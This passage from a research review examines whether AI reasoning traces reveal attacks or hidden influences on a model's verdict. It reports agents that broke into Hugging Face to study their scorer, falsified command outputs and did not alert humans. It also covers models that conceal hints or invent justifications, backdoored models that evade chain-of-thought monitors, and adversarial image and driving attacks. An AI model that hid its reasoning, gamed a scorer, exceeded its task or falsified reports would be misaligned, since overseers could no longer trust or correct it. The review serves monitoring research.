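When these models missed a phishing site, their explanations were almost always consistent with the wrong verdict. Most explanations also cited something reassuring about the site (63 of 100 for GPT and 76 for Gemini). Checking for contradictions between the explanation and the verdict would have caught very few of these errors.

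The "uncertain" answers contain far more warnings, and more than half of their explanations mention a suspicious address. The "uncertain" option may therefore move cases with conflicting evidence out of the "benign" group, leaving mostly errors in which the model found nothing wrong. If so, contradictions should be more common in detectors that must choose between two labels, like the audio detectors in *SARA*. Researchers could test this by running the same detector with and without the "uncertain" option.

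The figures also suggest a possible way to detect attacks. If attacks often produced a "benign" verdict with an explanation that mentions a suspicious address, as in the academic experiment example, that combination would stand out from ordinary errors. But that is a single published example from a different model and dataset.

Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, estimated how much each word of an email influenced the verdict and how much it influenced the explanation. Their score is close to 1 when the same words matter for both.

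A model's explanations can depend on the same words as its verdicts even when most of its verdicts on phishing emails are wrong. Llama 2 7B scored 0.97 for this agreement on phishing emails but recognised only 40% of them, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.95 and recognised 30%. Wizard 7B scored 0.12 and recognised 80%. Llama 2 scored 0.991 on a fake Chase Bank survey, which it called legitimate partly because the sender's name matched the bank. The test used 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones, so it can't establish that close agreement makes a model less accurate.

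### False features in image descriptions

*Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that directly tested what happens to a model's reasoning when an image attack targets only the answer. The experiment used MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which are small and old by current standards. The attacker had full access to the models and made changes to the images that a person would hardly notice.

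When the attack produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning also changed in 100% of cases for MiniGPT4, 97.9% for LLaVA and 84.3% for OpenFlamingo. A change may be uninformative, since the model may only be describing the background differently. Wang and colleagues also examined 100 cases per model from an attack that targeted the reasoning as well as the answer. Successful attacks usually altered a detail in the reasoning that mattered for the answer, while failed ones tended to leave such details alone.

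The printed examples show how the reasoning can change. One model mistakes a monkey for a giant panda and describes white patches on its ears, face and chest. In another example, the model calls a panda a bison and describes "a black and white photograph of a bison", attributing the panda's colouring to the photograph. In a third, the model mistakes a bison for a dog and reports a collar where the animal has a horn.

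Each description supports the wrong label, so a reader would need to see the picture to spot the mistake. A false description of a recording or a medical scan could be much harder to recognise, because untrained people can't easily check the evidence.

Wang and colleagues also found an attack that made the models answer without any reasoning, even though the instructions asked for it. On a set of questions that MiniGPT4 had originally answered correctly, this attack cut its accuracy to 2.9%, compared with 16.1% when the attack targeted only the answer. The researchers report that a simple check for missing reasoning raised too many false alarms, because simple images don't need reasoning.

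### Driving, medicine and content moderation

Two studies from 2026 examine what driving models write after an attack. Both use Alpamayo, a family of Nvidia models that write a short rationale and plan the car's path. The models produce a plan rather than a verdict, but the question is similar because a supervisor might read the rationale to check whether the plan is safe.

*Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack aimed only at the planned path changed the rationale in 90.5% of 200 clips. Another attack, designed to leave the rationale unchanged, caused a new collision in 52.6% of 154 scenes without altering a word of it. The researchers calculated these collisions by comparing planned paths with the recorded positions of other traffic.

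A rationale that the attack leaves unchanged can't help a supervisor who reads only the text. A changed rationale might not help either, because the supervisor has no original to compare it with and the new text may sound just as ordinary. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking the planned path directly.

The rationales were not very specific even without an attack. A language model that read only the rationale correctly predicted whether the car would come to a stop in 84.3% of 1,181 clips. Always predicting that it wouldn't stop would have been right in 75.5%. The most common rationale, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips, and the car's planned forward movement in those clips ranged from 10 to 208 metres. The rationales leave out much of what matters for safety, so an attacker can change it without changing the rationale.

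In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the model's text instructions but not its camera images. Changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated with errors in the path. For the older of two Alpamayo versions, successful attacks on the reasoning were followed by slightly fewer predicted collisions, while successful attacks on the path raised the collision rate by 5.8 percentage points. Parts of the reasoning, such as the object it mentions and the action it recommends, tended to change together. Teymoorianfard and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the altered reasoning stayed coherent, but parts can change together without agreeing with each other.

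No comparable test appears to exist for medical imaging or content moderation. *When Background Matters* (2026) includes examples of misdirected diagnoses from models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but examples can't show how often the reasoning kept the relevant evidence.

Moderation models decide whether text is harmful. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that generating their reasoning again almost never changed the verdict. It concludes that the verdict is fixed before the model writes its reasons, which only restate it. If so, the reasons would probably also restate a wrong verdict after an attack. But the models may have made the same points each time, and then a stable verdict would be only weak evidence about whether the verdict or the reasoning came first.

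### Damaged evidence and false accounts of it

In malware analysis and phishing detection, an attacker can give a wrong verdict a convincing trace by leaving the evidence in place and supplying a false explanation for it. The trace may then contain true observations with an innocent explanation. Because that explanation is a claim about the world, a reader can check it against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a digital signature or a brand's list of domains.

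When an attack damages the signal, the observations in the model's trace may be false. There is no outside record of whether a particular recording contains breathing or a photograph shows a collar, so the reader has to check the recording or photograph. A second tool that measures the feature could help, if the same damage doesn't also distort its measurements.

Whether a trace contradicts its verdict seems to depend on the model as well as on the kind of attack. In *SARA*, coherence drops more on average under acoustic attacks than under linguistic ones, although individual models differ. This suggests that damaging the input leaves more contradictions in the trace than persuading the model does. The image examples point the other way, because the model produced a story about a bison that fitted its answer, although the attacker had supplied none.

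One alteration can also work in both ways, depending on the detector. The false security story in the files misled Gemini through its meaning. Windows Defender, a conventional antivirus program, doesn't interpret such a story, but it missed 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had detected before the change. Choi and colleagues attribute these misses to changes in file structure that disrupted the patterns Defender uses for detection. A provenance check could expose the files' false claim, but it wouldn't restore those patterns.

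## Answers steered by planted hints: what the trace admits

The false story that misled Gemini reached the model as ordinary text, so Gemini could have repeated it in its trace, where an analyst could check it. Researchers have measured how often models' traces repeat a simpler kind of misleading text, a hint attached to a multiple-choice question.

### How a hint test works

Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. A trace that mentions the professor gives a reader some reason to doubt the answer, but one that argues for the option only on its merits does not.

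A switch to the hinted answer resembles a successful attack on a classifier, and the share of answers that switch corresponds to the attack success rate. But the hint is written in the prompt, so the model can disclose the cause of its error by repeating a phrase. An audio detector misled by background noise has no such phrase to repeat. The hint also leaves the question intact, so the model may work out the right answer before following the hint, whereas noise can damage the evidence the detector needs.

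Hint tests therefore resemble false claims in a malware file more than noise in a recording. They probably overestimate how often a trace would reveal why a detector went wrong.

### Thinking text and visible answer

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young gave 498 questions, each with six kinds of hint, to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models chose the wrong option that the hint favoured in 10,506 responses.

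Many products hide or summarise a model's thinking text, so the user normally reads only the visible answer. Young searched both the thinking text and the answer for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor" or "grader".

| Where a keyword appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither text | 1,236 | 11.8% |

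The thinking text contains a keyword in about 88% of these responses, and the visible answer contains one in about 33%.

The thinking-only share was 19.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 94.7% for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 steered answers contained a keyword.

A low thinking-only share can mean that a model usually mentions the hint in both its thinking and its answer, or that it often mentions the hint in neither. Keyword counts in a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), show both cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in 99.3% of its thinking texts and 79.9% of its answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash also had a fairly low thinking-only share, at 32.6%, but it mentioned the hint in only 59.5% of its thinking texts and 29.8% of its answers, so roughly 40% of its steered responses contained no keyword.

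The kind of hint mattered too.

| Hint | What the model reads | Steered responses | Keyword in thinking text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unethical information | The option comes from an answer key that someone accessed without permission | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,854 | 56.2% |
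| Metadata | A data tag lists this option as the answer | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern | No added text, but the wrong option always comes first | 186 | 40.9% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option | 2,037 | 38.7% |

Models mentioned the professor's hint most consistently, including it in both the reasoning trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases and in neither in only 2.4%. When the hint was presented as the model's own earlier answer, the final answer rarely mentioned that the model had followed it.

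### Giving way, and inventing a reason

In one of Young's examples, Step-3.5-Flash answered an anatomy question wrongly. In its thinking text, the model wrote that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, so A is correct. It then wrote that the answer key gives C and that it would go with C. Its visible answer was only the letter "C".

The thinking text contains the correct answer, the source of the wrong one and the point at which the model switched to it, none of which appear in the visible answer. In the opening example, a detector reports no breathing but still answers "real". The thinking text here is even more useful than that report because it also explains the contradiction.

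In another example, the hint favoured the claim that people with diabetes are less likely to get mineral deposits on a urinary catheter. In its thinking text, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports a different option. But in its visible answer, it argues that diabetes makes urine more dilute, leaving fewer minerals to form deposits. According to Young, this argument appears nowhere in the thinking text. A reader would need medical knowledge to reject it.

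Young read just over 60 responses to find such patterns and doesn't report how often models invented a justification. Among the models with high thinking-only shares, the most common pattern was an answer that gave only a letter.

This affects how to interpret the 55.4%. A bare letter satisfies the prompt's instruction to select exactly one answer but can't mention a hint, so some of the gap between the two texts may reflect brevity rather than concealment. Other cases look more deliberate. In one thinking text, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not state that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". Researchers could separate the two explanations by requiring every visible answer to include reasons.

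### What the keyword count leaves open

Young describes keyword matching as conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount disclosures. The keywords include "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", so a remark that an option is consistent with the data counts as disclosure of the consistency hint. Thinking texts often run to thousands of words, so these accidental matches have many more chances to occur there than in a short answer.

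The visual hint provides an unintended check on keyword matching. Each prompt contained one question, so the model could not detect that the wrong option always came first. Yet "pattern" or "sequence" appeared in about 62% of the responses that Young attributes to this hint. Most of these were probably ordinary uses of the words, as in a question about a DNA sequence. Words such as "professor" and "unauthorized" are much less likely to appear by accident, so accidental matches are a smaller problem for some other hints.

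Young collected 5,976 responses to questions without hints but doesn't report how often the same keywords appear in them, which would be the obvious control. Young also doesn't report how often the keywords appear in the roughly 25,000 responses in which a model saw a hint but didn't choose the wrong option the hint favoured. A model can mention the professor and then disagree. The 88% therefore measures recall without a matching figure for specificity, so we can't tell from it how well a mention of the hint separates steered answers from sound ones.

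Guan and colleagues published a test design in 2025 that includes this control. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model called Beam, uses this design, sampling 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without it. The method keeps only the questions on which the intervention clearly changes the model's behaviour, then scores a monitor on fresh responses. The score rewards the monitor for detecting the influence and for avoiding false alarms. With Young's single run per question, a chance change of answer could count as an effect of the hint. Repeated sampling makes that error less likely.

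About 6.5% of Young's responses also reached the output limit, which could have cut off a mention of the hint in the visible answer. Young gives a thinking-only share of 65.6% for these responses and 47.4% for the others. These figures imply an overall share of about 48.6%, well below the reported 55.4%, so the three reported percentages can't all describe the same set of responses. Young estimates that truncation changed the total by at most about three points, which is plausible given how few responses it affected. But 27% of Step-3.5-Flash's responses reached the limit, so its figure of 94.7% is less certain.

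### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Replacing the keywords with a more sophisticated judge still leaves the disclosure rate uncertain. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 steered responses, which exclude those with the visual hint. A set of 38 search patterns found disclosure in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models judged the responses that the patterns had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging all the responses by itself, found disclosure in 69.7%.

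For individual models, the panel method and Sonnet differed by up to 30.6 points. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%.

The two methods disagreed most about the professor hint, where the panel method found disclosure in 97.3% of responses and Sonnet in 53.9%. Only the panel method found disclosure in 883 of those responses, and only Sonnet found it in two. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The search patterns count this as disclosure because the model mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't because the model presents its conclusion as independent.

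That claim of independence is doubtful, because *Lie to Me* counts a response as steered only if the model answered differently without the hint. The trace's mention of the hint may still give a reader good reason to check the answer, but it isn't enough to make the trace an accurate account of why the model chose B. METR makes the same point about traces that are unfaithful but informative.

Young had no human labels to check the methods against. The language models on the panel also received only the first 4,000 characters (roughly 700 words) of each thinking text. If a model adopts the hinted answer at the end of a long trace, as Step-3.5-Flash did on the anatomy question, that part may fall outside the excerpt.

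### Why Anthropic found less disclosure

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, used the same six categories of hint and found much lower disclosure rates. Young's *Lie to Me* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, is 74.8%.

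Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. For example, Young stated the grader's expected answer in English, while Anthropic conveyed it through Python code. Young's version of the unethical hint also told the model directly to use the information. A model can easily repeat the wording of a plain statement or instruction, but if it infers the answer from code, it has to describe the influence in its own words.

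The studies also measured disclosure differently. Both used a Claude model as judge, but Young describes the judge in *Lie to Me* as applying a broader definition. In Young's data, switching from Sonnet to the panel method raises DeepSeek-R1's rate from 74.8% to 94.8%, so changing the judge alone can produce a large gap. The model may have changed too, since Young used DeepSeek-R1 through an online service that could have updated it.

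Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 36-point gap. The two figures are compatible, but neither is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1. Even by Young's more generous measure, the model did not disclose about a quarter of the hints that steered it.

Disclosure may also depend on whether the hint is right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may acknowledge harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working. If so, a detector should disclose an attacker's claim more often when it still has evidence against the claim than when the attack has removed that evidence.

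### Influences the model has to infer

Misleading text usually reaches a malware analyst's model inside a file, not in the analyst's question. To test whether the location matters, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a model receives files and search results. They then counted how often the trace recorded a decision to fit the answer to those preferences.

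All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool. The difference ranged from eight percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when the preference was stated in a summary.

This study has better controls than Young's. Gema and colleagues counted a response only if the same model took no firm position on the question when it wasn't given the information. A second judge gave higher rates for every model, but the main differences held. The percentages may not apply to malware, because a user's preference is different from false evidence about a file. But attackers' text usually reaches a detector by the route that produced less disclosure.

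*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) compares passing remarks with direct instructions. One remark mentions that people have criticised an airline's labour practices, and the model then has to choose a flight. In the other version, the user tells the model to act on this detail and to hide that it did so. A monitor based on GPT-5, given the exact detail to look for, then read the trace.

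The monitor caught 60% to 94% of the changed answers when the model had been instructed to conceal the influence. When the model had seen only a passing remark, with no such instruction, the detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower on another and about the same on the last. The instruction often made the model easier to catch because it tended to appear in the trace.

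Duzan and Cooper Stickland also made the detail harder to use by splitting it into a chain of facts that the model had to connect. On one task, this raised the share of changed answers that the monitor caught from 12% to 51%. The result supports the argument that traces reveal more when the model needs them to reach its answer.

### What users of closed models can read

Three of the seven models in that comparison were from the Claude 4.5 family. For these, the monitor read a summary of the thinking, because Anthropic's service doesn't return the full text. A company that builds a detector on such a model would also see only the summary. A low detection rate could then mean either that the model never wrote about the influence or that the summary left it out.

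Patients and doctors who use a chatbot often see only the explanation it gives. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on 100 medical exam questions, adding a line that named a wrong option as correct.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
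| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

The researchers collected an explanation with each answer, so letter-only answers can't account for ChatGPT's and Gemini's failure to mention the hint. Claude acknowledged the hint much more often but followed it about as often as the others did. Its 51% acknowledgment rate covers all the questions with a wrong hint, including those where it didn't follow the hint, so it isn't directly comparable with Young's rates for steered answers.

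Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases and checked a sample by hand, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements. With only 100 questions per model, the percentages are imprecise, but the contrast between Claude and the other two models is too large to be due to chance.

All three companies have since released newer models. OpenAI has published its own tests of how well a monitor can read reasoning traces, with results for several of its models, including GPT-5.4. Hint tests also become less informative as models learn to ignore hints, because the tests can examine only the answers that a hint has changed.

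### Models with planted triggers

A hint influences the answer through its meaning, but a backdoor trigger may be a phrase unrelated to the answer. If the trigger appeared in the trace, it could give an investigator a valuable lead, especially if the same odd phrase kept appearing alongside wrong verdicts.

Training can make a model rely on a cue without making it disclose the cue. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning that increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. The model had learned to exploit a flaw in its training task, and nobody had planted a trigger in it.

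A tampered model's trace can also omit the trigger, as *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) found in three open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed the tampering, so the study recommends checking whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. That check would miss a trace that argues for the wrong answer, as in the malware examples. In the same study, translating the models' internal activity into text revealed an anomaly shortly before the answer but never identified the trigger.

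## What human readers and investigators get from a trace

Software read most of the traces in the audio and hint studies, but in a newsroom or a court, a person reads the trace. A contradiction between the reasons and the verdict helps that person only if they notice it and become less sure of the verdict.

Researchers usually test what readers get from an explanation by giving people a claim or question with an AI system's answer, and showing the explanation to only some of them. Nobody attacked the AI in these experiments, and the wrong explanations came from ordinary mistakes or from instructions to argue for a false answer. But a reader who sees only the output can't tell what caused the error, so the results are still relevant to verdicts corrupted by an attack.

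### Coherent explanations for wrong answers

For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,192 Americans. Each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

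A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, making both effects more than 40% larger.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading such an explanation. This suggests that expertise may not protect readers, although people who rate themselves as knowledgeable aren't necessarily experts.

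The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and kept the best, so a typical GPT-3 explanation may have been less persuasive. One of the printed trivia items is also mislabelled, with "The black box in a plane is black" marked as true and the correct explanation, that flight recorders are orange, marked as deceptive. The results above come from the headlines, so this error doesn't affect them.

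*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with search engines as fact-checking aids in a study of 80 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The paper concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages a search engine retrieves.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 people and explanations from GPT-4o. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on half of them. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

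| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most pilot participants had answered wrongly. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17.2% of people answered correctly. People who saw the explanation were also more confident than those who saw the wrong answer alone (5.47 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

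Links to sources worked better, increasing agreement with correct answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones. Only about a quarter of people clicked a link, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. This supports the case for provenance checks in malware and phishing detection, because they too give the reader something to compare with the model's account.

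Results from more recent experiments conflict on how much harm explanations do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, participants without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time.

However, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations did not make people rely more on wrong advice in a fact-checking task. These explanations quoted relevant evidence and described how each quote contributed to the verdict, which may have made flaws easier to notice. The study also warns that evidence taken out of context could be very persuasive. Gemini's traces for disguised malware are similar, since they present suspicious behaviour as normal for a security product.

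Presenting both sides may also help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user judged it correct. If half of an AI's answers are wrong, and a reader accepts 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, false trust is about 43%. In the paper's experiment, with 25 people per group, false trust was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. A detector could likewise list the signs that a voice is human next to the signs that it is synthetic.

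Current models can also argue effectively for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The models shifted average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Later corrections reversed the harmful effect. The size of the effect may not carry over to detectors, because a conversation gives a model more chances to persuade than a short rationale does.

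These results apply most directly to coherent wrong reasoning, such as Gemma's comments on the synthetic American voice in *SARA* or the justifications some models invented in the hint studies. A reader given such a trace may be worse off than one given only the label.

### Explanations that contradict their own answer

The experiment by Kim and colleagues also includes the closest test of a contradictory explanation. They produced the wrong explanations by asking GPT-4o why a false answer was correct, and in three of the 12 cases it wrote something that contradicted the answer. In one, it wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

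People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent with the answer than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This is encouraging because the inconsistent texts resemble the output of a detector that reports no breathing but answers "real".

Kim and colleagues did not control which explanations contained a contradiction. The three contradictory explanations came from three questions that may have differed from the others in other ways. Each of these explanations also stated the facts needed to work out the right answer, so it gave readers more than a reason for doubt. The texts were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. The researchers warn that contradictions may have little effect when harder to spot.

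None of the 12 explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a correct verdict. That matters for audio detectors because the traces in *SARA* sometimes contradicted correct verdicts too.

Danry and colleagues studied logically invalid explanations, a related flaw in which the verdict doesn't follow from the reasons given. An audio detector would make this mistake if it called a voice real because the recording was in stereo. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = 0.02), but the researchers found no clear effect for true headlines. An irrelevant reason is different from a contradictory one, although a careful reader could object to either.

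People often miss flaws in longer reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed participants reasoning chains with errors inserted. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those with more trust noticed fewer errors. Participants were particularly bad at noticing omissions. If the same holds for detectors, an analyst who already believes a recording is genuine may be the least likely to notice that the trace describes a fake.

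In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who checked long reasoning traces called them repetitive and poorly organised. Several couldn't connect the premises to the conclusion when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. The six short comments in a *SARA* trace should be easier to check than thousands of words of reasoning.

No experiment appears to have given readers two matched explanations for the same compromised verdict, one coherent and one contradictory. Such an experiment would also need to include correct verdicts with contradictory explanations, to measure how often readers wrongly overrule the detector.

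Studies of deepfake explanations have concentrated on what people say about them. *LayLens* (2025) asked 15 people to examine ten manipulated images each. Participants preferred simplified explanations in 65.3% of cases, and 80% said the experience had improved their confidence in detecting deepfakes. But the study included no genuine images and didn't measure whether people noticed a wrong verdict, so it can't show that this confidence was justified. *XPlainVerse* (2026), a large benchmark for deepfake explanations, also asked people to rate explanations on qualities such as readability, usefulness and persuasiveness.

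A reader who notices a contradiction still has to decide which part to believe, and checking the recording may not settle it. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 80 videos without AI help and were right 63.3% of the time on one set and 59.5% on the other. When they judged the same videos again after feedback, their accuracy rose to about 68%, but across both rounds their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. So an untrained reader is better placed to refer a suspicious case to a specialist than to replace the verdict with their own.

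### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators with more time and better tools have learned a great deal from reasoning traces. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the full reasoning of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

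The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Within hours of starting to share messages, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything.

The agents' reasoning showed that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag by the wrong method, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check. A record of the agents' actions alone would suggest that they wanted to steal answers, and investigators would have struggled to infer the mistaken belief from it.

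METR had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI systems chose the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

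The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing. A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

The reasoning was sometimes more reliable than the record of actions. Agents had falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. METR found no evidence that agents had tried to manipulate their reasoning, although it could have missed subtler falsification of their actions.

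METR acknowledges that the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so its investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. They sometimes noticed its errors only much later. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. They also didn't have time to check the motive labels carefully.

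METR's data was also incomplete. It estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' message board activity between 7 and 13 July, and its investigation did not cover later events. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the reasoning, so the report paraphrases other passages.

A stated motive may also differ from what caused the behaviour. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an account of similar investigations, recommends changing the prompt or the environment to see whether the behaviour changes, and comparing the results of several methods. METR couldn't run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

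METR investigated the agents after the attack and did not test a classifier. The agents were the attackers, and nobody had altered an input to corrupt a verdict. METR already knew about the attack and examined agents that had used the message board, so its findings can't show how often similar reasoning appears when nothing is wrong.

The agents also needed written reasoning more than an audio detector does. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on it for hard tasks. The inquiry shows that traces can help explain a known incident, especially alongside messages and action records, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a detector's few sentences about pitch and breathing.

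### What US courts require

A forensic analyst who presents a detector's finding in a US federal court has to satisfy the rule on expert testimony. Under *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, in the U.S. Code (2023), the side offering the testimony must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
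- it results from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the case.

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* attributes the rule's current wording to concerns that forensic experts often claimed more certainty than their methods supported and that some courts were ignoring the requirements for sufficient data and reliable application.

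The rule doesn't require a detector to give written reasons. An expert could use test results on similar recordings, including error rates and performance under attack, to support a detector that gives only a label. A detector with an eloquent rationale but no such results would be harder to defend. Nguyen and colleagues are right that a court learns little from a bare label, but generated reasons don't show that the detector is reliable.

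A rationale that describes a method applied to a particular recording may only appear to meet the fourth requirement. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a similar problem in school mathematics, where 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems came with traces that failed a check of their steps. The gap between correct answers and valid traces grew as problems became harder than those in the training data. The study doesn't claim that the models did no useful reasoning internally. But if the same gap exists in audio detection, a correct verdict would not show that the detector had applied the method its text describes, especially on unfamiliar recordings.

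The trace is more useful as a list of things to check. If missing breaths are on the list, the expert can listen for them, measure the pauses and testify about the results. If the trace contradicts the verdict, the opposing lawyer has an obvious subject for cross-examination.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves open how courts should treat software output that someone presents without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same four requirements to that output. The draft quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* makes an exception for basic scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the responsible committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association had opposed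 it as redundant and that a small conference on the draft was planned for the autumn.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its Annex III list of high-risk systems includes those that law enforcement uses to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A deepfake detector used for this purpose would probably qualify. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

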